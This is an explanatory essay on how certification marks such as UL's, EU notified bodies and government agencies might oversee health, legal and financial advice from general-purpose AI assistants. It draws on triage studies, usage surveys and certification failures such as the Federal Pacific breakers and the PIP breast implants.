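# Certification marks and government regulation as ways to oversee advice from general-purpose AI assistants

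## What is being compared, and what is there to oversee?

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests on almost any subject, and their makers do not sell them for one stated task. Many people now use them for advice on health, law, money and technical matters. Most countries license at least some of the people who give such advice for a living, but these licensing systems mostly do not cover an assistant's everyday answers. Proposals for overseeing those answers borrow from private certification, in which a company such as Underwriters Laboratories tests a product and lets its maker display a seal, and from regulation by public agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a medical device off the market.

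### A question about chest pain

Suppose a 55-year-old man has had a tight feeling in his chest since dinner. At eleven at night, he describes it to an AI assistant and asks whether he can wait until morning. The hour is typical, since seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, according to *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own product, ChatGPT. The assistant replies, calmly and fluently, that reflux is the most likely cause and that he should see a doctor if the pain is still there tomorrow.

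He has almost no way to judge that reply. He would need the knowledge he is asking for to know whether it is right. He will not learn much from the outcome either, because most chest pain does not come from a heart attack, and he will usually be fine in the morning even if waiting was bad advice. He also sees only his own conversation, not the thousands of replies the same product gave to people with similar pain, so he cannot tell how often it is wrong. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer cannot assess their quality even after using them.

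User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of quality. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, but many of the answers they received could still have been wrong.

He may also have left out the detail that matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone named the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, so a tester who examined only the models would have passed them. Participants who used the same models named it in fewer than 34.5%. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, attributes the gap partly to users who gave incomplete information or misread the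 output, and partly to models that fixed on a single term or answered similar symptoms inconsistently. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a user forgets to mention.

Specialists have trouble judging the advice too. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the New York medical school. They wrote 60 scenarios, had three physicians set the right level of urgency for each, and ran every scenario under 16 conditions, for 960 interactions. The product "under-triaged" more than half of the emergencies, advising slower care than the physicians thought necessary. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. When friends or family in a scenario played down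 the symptoms, advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6). *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later paper on medical triage, cites the same study's finding that the product also over-triaged 64.8% of cases suited to home care. An assistant that sent everybody to hospital would do well under a standard that counted only missed emergencies.

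In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenge the exact emergency figure, 51.6%. They point out that it represents 33 of 64 replies, all from four short case descriptions, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. They put the basic version of those four cases to six other models. Under-triage was 17% with the original exam-style prompt, which forces the model to pick a letter from A to D. It was 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered the same message with a letter. Every free-text reply scored as a failure advised seeing someone the same day, which the scoring counted as the 24-to-48-hour option instead of the emergency department. A physician gave an independent opinion on 15 disputed answers, and that opinion fell within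 the benchmark's range of correct answers only six times.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their work does not show that it is safe, and the asthma reply is worrying whatever the overall rate. But nobody should assume that the 51.6% figure applies to real use. How much dangerous advice a test finds depends a good deal on who wrote the marking scheme, whether a certifier or a university runs the test.

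Ten minutes later the man with chest pain can ask the same product about a tax deduction, a letter from his landlord, or which cleaning products he must not mix. In early 2026 OpenAI tried giving a limited group of users a separate space for health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the health conversations of people with access took place outside that space, so an overseer who looked only there would have missed most of the health advice. In July the company let users draw on their connected medical records anywhere in ChatGPT.

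The question about cleaning products is harder to oversee because the same answer can keep one person from gassing himself in the bathroom and tell another how to make a toxic gas. Abilities and answers that can help one person and let another do harm are called *dual use*. An overseer of chest-pain advice mostly wants correct and complete answers, but for some chemistry questions such answers are dangerous because they give people what they need to do harm.

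### How many people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. By the company's count, more than 200 million people asked about healthcare in a given week in January, or one in four of its more than 800 million regular users. By July, the count was more than 300 million.

Surveys measure chatbot use without relying on a company's logs. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share of adults using them in 2024 at a third. In the June 2026 survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That last group, roughly 40 million people, is asking some version of the chest-pain question. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*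 (2026), by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, found a similar share using chatbots for health information, 32% over the past year.

Legal and financial advice is less common, but not rare. The British legal charity JUSTICE and a university research group surveyed 3,287 people for the charity's report *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. They asked what to say to a bailiff on the phone, what to do about a landlord who wanted the whole deposit, and what an email from their own solicitor meant. Only 6% relied on AI alone, but the chatbot users were less likely than other people in disputes to have had help from a solicitor or barrister.

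In the Gallup report *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports that 18% of Americans who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI tools. Three-quarters of adults sought guidance, so about one adult in seven used AI for it. Only 3% of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, so people are using a source they do not much trust.

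Some people also think that someone already checks the advice AI assistants give. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% believed they could get compensation from an official scheme if the advice went wrong.

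### Marks, certifiers and agencies

A *certification mark* is a sign that a named body, the *certifier*, has checked a product or an organisation against a published standard. The certifier grants the mark, even if someone else wrote the standard. A purely private mark is voluntary, and a maker buys the check because customers, shops or insurers want to see the mark.

A *notified body* is a certifier, usually a private company, that a European Union state has designated to approve products before sale. Makers of higher-risk medical devices need its certificate to sell them in the EU. The closest counterpart in AI policy is the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private AI assessor that a government has designated or licensed.

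*Agency regulation* means oversight by a public body authorized by statute to set rules, inspect, impose penalties or bar products. The agency does not have to do all of this with its own staff. For instance, much of the evidence the FDA reviews about a new device comes from the manufacturer.

These schemes differ in who writes the standard, who tests, who pays, who can stop the product, and what effect the result has in court.

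The standard would have to specify what the assistant should ask the man with chest pain, when it should send him to an emergency department, and how many needless trips are acceptable for each heart attack caught. The last is a value judgment, and a private committee and a legislature might make it differently.

The tester's freedom from the developer's control matters more than who the tester is. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy organisation, Bogen (2025) ties independence to who controls the assessment. If the developer decides which systems the assessor sees, what the assessor may ask and whether the findings are published, the assessment gives little assurance. Timing also matters, because developers change their products after testing. Ramaswamy's team tested ChatGPT Health at a single point in time, and its developer has since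 changed the underlying models. Any lasting scheme therefore needs *surveillance*, which means checks made after a mark or approval is granted, such as factory visits for a toaster or repeat tests and incident reports for an assistant.

People usually distrust certifiers because of who pays them. In a *client-pays model*, the company under review chooses and pays its certifier, so a strict certifier may lose the client to a lenient one. The fear is *capture*, in which an overseer's judgment shifts towards the interests of those it oversees. Government agencies can also be captured, through fees, lobbying, or officials who hope for a job in the industry.

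Private and public bodies differ most in their power to stop a product. A private certifier can withdraw its seal, but the maker can go on selling without it unless a law or buyer requires the seal.

The last question arises if the man waits and has a heart attack, and his family sues. A court might treat the mark as evidence that the maker took care, or give it no weight. Or the law might contain a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it met a stated standard. A safe harbour gives companies a strong reason to seek the mark, but it also makes a lax standard much more harmful to the people who rely on the advice.

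The table gives the usual answers, but individual schemes vary. Licensed-verifier schemes vary the most because the laws and bills that create them are new and differ from one another.

| | Purely private mark | Notified body | Licensed verifier (IVO) | Agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the standard? | A private standards body, or the certifier itself | EU law sets the requirements; standards bodies fill in technical detail | Statute or a public office sets the aims; the verifier may propose the tests | The legislature and the agency |
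| Who tests? | The certifier | The notified body, which reviews the maker's evidence and audits its quality system | The verifier | The agency, which inspects and reviews evidence, much of it from the maker |
| Who pays? | The maker | The maker | Usually the AI developer | Taxpayers, often with fees from makers |
| Who can stop the product? | Nobody; the certifier can only withdraw the mark | The notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate that the maker needs for sale; national authorities can order a product off the market | The government, if statute says so; the verifier can only withhold or withdraw its finding | The agency, sometimes through a court |
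| What does the result do in court? | May serve as evidence of care | Permits sale, but does not excuse the maker from liability for a defect | Some proposals attach a safe harbour | A breach counts against the maker; compliance helps it and occasionally blocks a claim |

Most working schemes fall somewhere between purely private and purely public. Governments often make a private mark compulsory. US workplace-safety rules, for example, require certification by a recognised private laboratory for many kinds of electrical equipment. In 2021, New York City similarly required audits of AI hiring tools. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judges that law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, so a legal duty to have an audit does not by itself make the audit useful. The 2026 proposals that CDT surveys cover the whole range from private to public: independent audits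 of particular uses, a market of IVOs, a single semi-independent testing body, and a government office that would approve AI systems before release.

Before any of these arrangements can apply, somebody has to decide what kind of product the assistant is. That often depends on its *intended purpose*, the use that its maker states or implies (called "intended use" in US law). The FCA takes this approach to financial advice. It does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but it would probably have authority over a tool that a firm sets up specifically to give financial advice. A user could get the same paragraph about pension funds from both, even though the FCA would oversee only the specialized tool.

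Makers have an obvious reason to keep the stated purpose vague, but they also have a fair complaint about what happens when it is specific. OpenAI argues that the FDA's practice of judging devices disease by disease could oblige a company to show how its AI performs on every potential disease, which it calls "neither feasible nor necessary". The company would gain from lighter review, and it is giving its own opinion when it says such testing is unnecessary. Its claim about feasibility is harder to dismiss, because Ramaswamy's team needed 960 interactions to test triage alone, and its rate for emergencies was still based on four cases.

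## How does a private safety mark such as UL's work?

Some of the new certificates for AI products copy the scheme of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that has tested electrical goods since 1894. Fire insurers backed the first laboratory because they paid for fire damage. The UL mark, the letters UL in a circle, appears on lamps, toasters and extension leads.

### Insurers and the World's Fair

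For the World's Fair of 1893, builders in Chicago ran miles of electrical wiring through halls made of plaster and jute. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. According to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), local underwriters (the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts) sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to check the wiring and exhibits. The insurers then covered the fair, at least partly because of his inspections.

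Merrill had already urged his employers in Boston, an association of fire insurers, to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had turned him down. In Chicago, the insurers and some equipment makers backed him. Brady (2023), in *129 Years*, values his first equipment at $350. Merrill signed his first report on March 24, 1894, on an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof and nonabsorbent insulation. He agreed that it was fireproof but would not accept it as an electrical insulator. In 1895 he and a few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

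Insurers had an interest in product testing because they paid when a faulty switch burned down a shop. An insurer could not examine every switch in every shop, but it could ask whether a laboratory it trusted had tested that model. UL's Illinois charter therefore let it make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their goods to insurance organisations. In 1906 UL began issuing labels for individual goods, backed by factory inspections, and by 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month.

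The insurers' national board at first helped to fund UL. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the board and began to support itself with fees from manufacturers, so the client-pays model in American product safety is more than a century old. An official of the board had worried that lawsuits over UL's decisions would involve the insurers, and Merrill wanted to be free of what outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

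Two arrangements limited manufacturers' influence over the laboratory. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and councils made up largely of insurance underwriters had to approve the laboratory's findings. About half of the products submitted around 1916 passed. That figure comes from UL's own history, a flattering book that also claims, without measurement, that UL prevented "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths. Still, a laboratory that rejected about half the products it was paid to test was probably not selling its approval.

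### One radio, from the standard to the shop

In the 1960s, UL engineer John Drengenberg handled a long series of radios that the Indiana company Arvin made for Sears department stores. One radio's path shows how the scheme works, and most of the steps have changed little since.

A private safety mark starts with a written standard, which lists the ways a type of product can hurt someone and sets a test for each. By 1987 UL had 534 standards, and it revised more than 200 of them that year. Manufacturers, retailers, insurers, officials and consumers all contribute to the standards. UL used to consult many of them only after its engineers had written a draft, but since the late 1990s outside panels have taken part from the beginning.

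The maker then sends in samples for a *type test*, in which the laboratory tests one or a few units to represent every unit of the same design. In one of Drengenberg's tests, a blow to the bottom of a radio cracked the case enough for someone to reach in and touch a live part. UL told the radio's maker, Arvin, which reinforced the case. Some months later, Drengenberg turned over a radio of that style in a Sears store and saw the reinforcement. This is one engineer's story about his own employer, but it shows how a test before sale can get a hazard fixed before it causes the kind of injury that leads to a lawsuit.

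Once the design passes, UL lists it in a public directory. A full listing covers what UL calls "reasonably foreseeable hazards to life and property". UL also checks some products only for particular hazards, such as shock or fire, and separately approves components that other companies build into their own products. A shopper who sees UL's mark on a battery may not realise that UL has not examined the machine around it.

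UL owns its mark and permits makers of listed products to use it. The Lanham Act, the US trademark law of 1946, protects such marks only if the owner keeps control of them, so UL could weaken its legal position if it stopped checking. According to UL Solutions' *FUStart Presentation* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, some makers may use the mark as soon as they receive a notice of authorisation, while others must first pass an inspection of their initial production. A maker takes on continuing duties, often without signing anything new. Under UL Solutions' *Follow up Service Terms* (2024), a company accepts the inspections and their fees by using the mark, admitting an inspector or paying a bill, whichever comes first. Since 1969 UL has expected manufacturers to reimburse it for losses from marked products that fall short of its standards, which matters if an injured buyer sues UL.

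Later inspections are normally unannounced. A UL field engineer visits the factory, picks random samples of the marked goods, and compares them with a file describing the design that passed. The engineer also checks the maker's records, confirms that its test instruments are in good order, and sometimes watches the maker run its own tests (UL, 2023). In 1977 UL made 254,000 factory inspections and issued 2 billion marks, or roughly one inspection for every 8,000 marks. Such a small sample can work because radios from the same production line are nearly identical.

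If a sample does not match, the engineer writes a variation notice, and the maker has to correct the fault. UL (2014) sets minimum requirements for the maker's response. As a last resort, UL can withdraw permission to use the mark, which hurts the maker only if somebody insists on the mark.

### Who insists on the mark

UL's mark is voluntary, but insurers and large retailers have given manufacturers reasons to get it. Insurers came first. In the 1910s, UL sent favourable test results directly to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. Later, Sears had UL test thousands of the products it sold, and in 2003 the hardware chain Lowe's made UL its preferred certifier. A manufacturer that wants to sell through such a chain has little choice about getting the mark. In the mid-1950s, European manufacturers had trouble selling in the United States because their products lacked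 it, and at the US government's request a UL vice president toured Europe to arrange certification.

Building and electrical codes reach further because they become law once a city or state adopts them. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes model codes, built UL's test data into its rules. In 1914 it agreed with UL and the insurers' board that UL alone would judge whether devices were technically suitable. Local officials still rely on private laboratories. In *Electrical testing labs* (2020), for example, the building department of the City of Boise, Idaho, refers readers to a federal list of recognised laboratories.

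That list belongs to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency. OSHA's certification rules cover 39 types of product used at work. The agency has no authority over manufacturers, as OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* explains, so employers are responsible for using certified products. An OSHA inspector who finds an unmarked machine can penalise the employer. Employers therefore buy marked machines, so manufacturers pay for certification even though OSHA doesn't require them to.

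OSHA checks the laboratories but does not write the test standards or test the machines. A laboratory that applies must show that it can do the tests, that it inspects actual production, and that it is completely independent of the makers, sellers and workplace users of what it certifies. Manufacturers may still choose the laboratory and pay its fees. OSHA staff generally visit the laboratory, and the agency publishes its preliminary finding for 30 days of public comment. Once approved, the laboratory is audited by OSHA and must apply for renewal every five years.

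Before 1988, only UL and Factory Mutual, both with roots in fire insurance, could certify products under OSHA's rules, according to the agency's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999). MET Laboratories, a smaller firm in Baltimore, sued OSHA in the 1980s to have UL's name removed from the rules, and won. OSHA opened the programme to any qualified laboratory in 1988 and recognised the first, MET, in 1989.

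Rivals could now certify products to standards that UL had spent decades writing. OSHA treats every laboratory recognised for a standard as capable of applying it, and does not rank them by experience or equipment. Any recognised mark will satisfy an OSHA inspector, so a manufacturer can choose a laboratory for the lowest price or the quickest answer. Competition broke up a near-monopoly and presumably made certification cheaper and faster. It also gave laboratories a reason to keep their clients happy, and the best evidence on how paid checkers respond to that pressure comes from other industries.

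UL had no sales force until the late 1980s. Loring Knoblauch, its president from 2001 to 2004, cut 2,400 jobs, hired 2,500 new people and added 400 customer-service agents, who largely separated the engineers from the manufacturers they had known for years. By 2004 nearly half the staff had worked there for less than four years. Underwriters Laboratories calls the loss of veterans a "brain drain" that later managers had to reverse by rehiring some of them, but presents the greater attention to customers as an improvement. It probably was one for the firms waiting on a certificate, though a shopper might reasonably have preferred the experienced engineers.

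### A certifier on the stock exchange

UL was a non-profit for most of its history. In 2011 its trustees approved a plan to move testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, while standards and research stayed with the non-profit side. The non-profit parent at first owned all the company's shares. Outside investors have been able to buy some on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024, but UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that a non-profit affiliate, UL Standards & Engagement, still controls most of the votes.

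UL Solutions had more than 80,000 customers in 2025 and took in about $3.1 billion. It reported net income of $345 million for the year (UL Solutions, 2026). Its annual report lists revenue of $851 million from certification testing and $1,006 million from "ongoing certification services."

Clients pay UL for testing whether their products pass or fail, so UL has no reason to pass a product just to collect the testing fee. But UL earns no follow-up fees from a product that fails, and it stops earning them when a product loses its mark. More than half of UL Solutions' certification income now comes from this ongoing work, so a strict decision can cost the company years of revenue, even if its engineers never consider that when they judge a product. UL also has a reason to be strict, because clients are paying for its name and a scandal could damage all of its business at once.

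### Federal Pacific's circuit breakers

UL's calibration tests check that a circuit breaker carries its rated current without interruption and cuts the power within a set time when the current is too high. Federal Pacific Electric sold a line of household breakers called Stab-Lok that carried UL's mark.

Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought Federal Pacific in 1979. In June 1980 Reliance told the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for dangerous consumer goods, that many of Federal Pacific's breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. The commission ran its own tests, and the breakers failed some of the calibration tests. In a 1982 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Reliance said that Federal Pacific had obtained the UL listings "through the use of deceptive and improper practices", as *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in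 Millions of Homes* (2018) recounts.

Reliance argued that the breakers tripped reliably at most overloads, and that where they might not, the current was too weak to heat household wiring dangerously. CPSC (1983) could neither accept nor refute this. Its staff estimated that finding out whether Reliance was right would cost several million dollars, when the whole agency's budget was $34 million, and it closed the case in March 1983. In 2011 it added a note to its announcement of the closure to stress that it had never decided whether the breakers were safe.

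A New Jersey court went further on the question of fraud, ruling in 2002 that the company had "knowingly and purposefully distributed circuit breakers which were not tested to meet UL standards". InspectAPedia's *Federal Pacific Electric, FPE Stab Lok Electrical Panels & Circuit Breakers* quotes the decision. Twenty-five years after Reliance had gone to the commission, *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005), from ASHI, an association of home inspectors, reported that some original owners might collect up to triple damages.

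The deception is well established, but the number of fires it caused is uncertain. UL's written test seems to have been sound, since the commission found the fault by running it. But UL's factory visits did not ensure that the breakers on sale could pass the test, because the maker was willing to cheat. Withdrawing the mark would not have removed breakers that were already installed. Only a recall could have begun to remove them, and the public agency with the power to seek one could not afford to gather the evidence.

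### Hoverboards

Hoverboards, the two-wheeled self-balancing scooters that were a popular Christmas present in 2015, posed a different problem because UL had no certification for the whole machine. Many sellers advertised UL-compliant battery packs or chargers, but buyers could learn little from this about how safe the parts would be once they were wired together in a plastic shell and the scooter hit a kerb.

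Between December 1, 2015 and February 17, 2016, people in 24 states reported 52 hoverboard fires to the CPSC. The fires destroyed two homes and a car and caused more than $2 million in total damage. International Business Times' *Hoverboard Safety* also reported an allegation that Swagway, a popular brand, had put counterfeit UL marks on its boards. US customs officers had already seized more than two million products with fake UL marks in 1997.

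UL produced a standard, UL 2272, within about two months of the first of those fires. It covers the battery, charger and electrical drive train as a single system. UL announced on February 2 that it was ready to certify boards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Feds declare hoverboards lacking UL certification unsafe*. On February 18 Howell (2016), the commission's acting head of compliance, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers, urging them to meet the standard. Fox News' *Regulators warn hoverboard manufacturers, retailers to make sure toy is safe* (2016) reported that the commission would seize or recall boards that did not. This made a private standard very hard to ignore, though it was only a few weeks old and still officially voluntary. Kaye (2018), also writing for the commission, later warned that it might treat any board that fell short of UL 2272 as a "substantial product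 hazard".

In 2016 the commission said that the fires would not have happened if the boards had met the standard. This judgment about the batteries is plausible, because the standard deals directly with the part that was catching fire, but it is not based on a comparison of fires before and after. The standard also does not protect a rider who falls off. Product Law Perspective points out that UL 2272 does not cover the "overall safety" of the board, and a parent who sees the mark could easily think that it does.

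### A checklist

UL's history suggests four conditions for a mark of this kind to work:

- **The hazard is known.** Engineers have to know what can go wrong before they can write a test for it. Merrill's asbestos paper resisted fire, and UL's work helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools, but his test could not warn anyone about the fibres in people's lungs. Records of real accidents help too. Baron Whitaker, UL's president in the 1970s, told Congress that manufacturers resisted safer designs unless someone could show that the existing design was causing accidents.

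- **The test is repeatable.** Two competent laboratories should reach the same result on the same product, or OSHA would have no good reason to treat their marks as equal. UL sends engineers round to its own inspectors for a similar reason, so that a factory in one state does not face a different reading of the rules from a factory in another.

- **The product stays the same after testing.** The mark covers a product as it left the factory. If someone modifies it later, only a new evaluation on site can establish whether it still meets UL's requirements, according to IAEI Magazine's *UL Question Corner*, a column for electrical inspectors.

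- **The payer bears the losses.** The insurers who funded Merrill lost money when he missed a dangerous switch. UL has met this condition only loosely since 1917, because a manufacturer pays for the test and much of the cost of a fire falls on other people. For decades afterwards, insurers kept a good deal of control without paying the fees: an executive of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938.

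## How do Europe's notified bodies approve medical devices, and how have they failed?

Unlike UL, Europe's notified bodies can keep a product off the market. Nobody can sell a pacemaker in the European Union without a certificate from one. For about three decades, Europe has let private certifiers decide which medical devices may go on sale, and some people now propose a similar system for AI.

### From a stated purpose to a CE mark

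Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads a user's description of chest pain and tells the user whether to go to hospital. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the company starts by stating the software's intended purpose. The label, instructions, advertising and the company's own clinical evaluation count as statements of that purpose. If none of them mentions a medical use, the software is generally not a medical device and the rest of the procedure does not apply.

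The purpose then determines the risk class. Wheelchairs are in class I, hearing aids in IIa, ventilators in IIb and breast implants in III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in IIb if those decisions could lead to serious harm or surgery, and in III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. On a plain reading, chest-pain software belongs in class III, because a man who wrongly stays at home may die. The company might argue for a lower class by describing the product as background reading for doctors, so the wording of the purpose can affect how much scrutiny the same code receives.

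For most class I products, the maker only has to declare that it has met the rules. For higher-class devices, it must apply to a notified body, and it may choose any body in the EU designated for that type of device. It cannot apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals. These rules make it harder to shop around after a rejection, but a maker can still start with the body it expects to be quickest or most accommodating.

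The notified body audits the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, purchasing, production and complaints. It also reviews a technical file containing the device's design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. Reviewers read the file of every class III device, but for most products in the middle classes they read only a sample of the maker's files. UL's engineers did the strike test on Arvin's radio themselves, whereas a notified body would usually read the maker's report of such a test.

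If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and prints the letters CE on the product, followed by a four-digit number identifying the body. A wheelchair that nobody outside the company has checked also carries the letters CE, but without the number, and few buyers are likely to notice the difference.

Auditors return at least once a year and must come unannounced at least once every five years. Makers must also report serious incidents to national authorities.

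Each EU country has an authority that designates and supervises the notified bodies based there. Before designating one, the authority assesses the applicant's staff, procedures and independence together with experts from the European Commission (the EU's executive) and other member states. The country then notifies the Commission of its choice, hence the name. A certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU, so patients in Portugal depend on how well Slovakia or Germany supervises its notified bodies.

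### Breast implants filled with industrial silicone

Jean-Claude Mas founded the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in 1991. It made silicone breast implants and sold them around the world. In October 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company, to assess its quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file for PIP's implants, which listed a medical-grade gel from an American supplier.

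From 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, and PIP knew about every visit in advance. Mas later told investigators that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the auditors. During those years the auditors did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. The law at the time allowed notified bodies to make surprise visits but did not routinely require them.

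TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it and that its task was to check the quality system and the design documents, not the implants. That is a fair description of the contract, but the arrangement was weak because the auditors were checking whether PIP had sound procedures on paper, which it did. They might have found from invoices that the factory was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold, and a chemical test of an implant from a hospital shelf could have exposed the substitution.

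In 2000 America's FDA inspected PIP's production of salt-water implants and sent Mas a warning letter listing serious manufacturing faults. The letter did not concern PIP's silicone gel, so it would not have revealed the later fraud, but it gave anyone who read it a reason to look at the company more closely.

The fraud came to light after French surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often and told the national regulator. Its inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and found that most implants made since 2001 contained a gel that did not match the file. The regulator stopped sales that month, and PIP went into liquidation. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women to have their implants removed as a precaution.

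Estimates of the number of women affected range from 300,000 to 400,000, in about 65 countries. The medical harm was serious, but less so than some early reports suggested. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but it found no evidence that the gel was toxic or caused cancer. Many women still had a second operation or worried for years. A court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013. Victims' suits against TÜV Rheinland continued for much longer and had conflicting results.

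PIP had cheated its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as Federal Pacific had cheated UL over its circuit breakers. TÜV Rheinland's certificate had more legal force than UL's mark, because PIP could not sell implants in Europe without it, but that did not make the inspections better.

### A fake hip and a bag for oranges

TÜV Rheinland could say that a criminal had lied to it. Journalists later tested how notified bodies would respond to documents showing that a device was dangerous.

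In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of an invented Asian manufacturer. They presented notified bodies with a design for a metal-on-metal artificial hip, with faults copied from a real hip that its maker had recalled in 2010. Metal-on-metal hips can shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue. A notified body in Slovakia was prepared to approve the design.

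Two years later the Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten wrote a file that presented a mandarin orange net as a surgical mesh, an implant that supports a woman's pelvic organs. She took the file to three notified bodies, and all three responded encouragingly. Her work helped start the Implant Files, an international investigation of the device industry that newspapers published in 2018.

Neither product received a certificate, and a later stage of review might have stopped both. The reporters were also looking for weak certifiers and approached only a few, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often notified bodies approve bad devices. But a maker needs only one notified body to approve its device, because that certificate lets it sell throughout the European market. One careless certifier out of several dozen can therefore do a great deal of damage. Any market of licensed AI verifiers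 would have the same weakness unless somebody closed the careless ones quickly.

### Were devices approved first in Europe less safe?

Scandals and stings cannot show whether Europe's system did worse overall. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) tried to find out in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* by following 309 new high-profile devices that had entered the European market. Of these, 245 were for the heart and blood vessels, 36 were orthopaedic and 28 were neurological, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

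Authorities or makers later issued safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for differences between the groups and for time on the market, Hwang and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 2.9. This means that at any given time after approval, a device approved first in Europe was almost three times as likely to have its first alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true increase could be modest or very large.

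Manufacturers chose where to seek approval first, so devices were not assigned to Europe or America at random. A company with a risky design or thin evidence had good reason to choose Europe, and roughly a hundred of the 232 devices had no American approval at all. The comparison is therefore partly between different kinds of product. Alerts are also an imperfect measure of injuries, because a country that monitors its devices more closely may issue more alerts about equally safe ones.

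24x7's *Study*, a trade-press report, reasonably questions why a device that the United States also eventually approved should be worse for having been approved in Europe first. One possible answer is that makers fix faults between the two approvals, so Europeans receive the early version. Another is that the ratio mostly reflects which devices makers sent to Europe. If so, the finding would still count somewhat against the European system, since a lenient reviewer attracts weak applicants, but it would not show that a notified body and the FDA would have decided differently on the same file.

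European patients did get some devices much sooner than American patients. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined ten heart and blood-vessel treatments that used 27 newly CE-marked devices. Europe had authorised them three to seven years before the United States, and only seven of the 27 devices also had FDA approval.

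Some of the devices that reached Europe early were valuable. Artificial heart valves that doctors thread through a blood vessel received CE marks in 2007, four years before the first American approval. In the main American trial among patients too ill for open surgery, about 31% of those who received the valve died within a year, against 51% of those who had standard treatment. For a frail patient in 2008, a delay of several years could easily have been fatal. But the trial did not report until 2010, so the first European patients benefited from the valve after accepting it without that evidence. Other patients took the same risk with less successful devices and fared badly.

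Early approval did not always mean early use, either. Hwang said in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for results from American trials before recommending a device, which he thought was justified. If so, some European doctors were relying on evidence that American regulation had forced companies to collect. Those results were often slow to appear. Makers or researchers had published the main trial for only 37 of the 75 devices that counted as major innovations.

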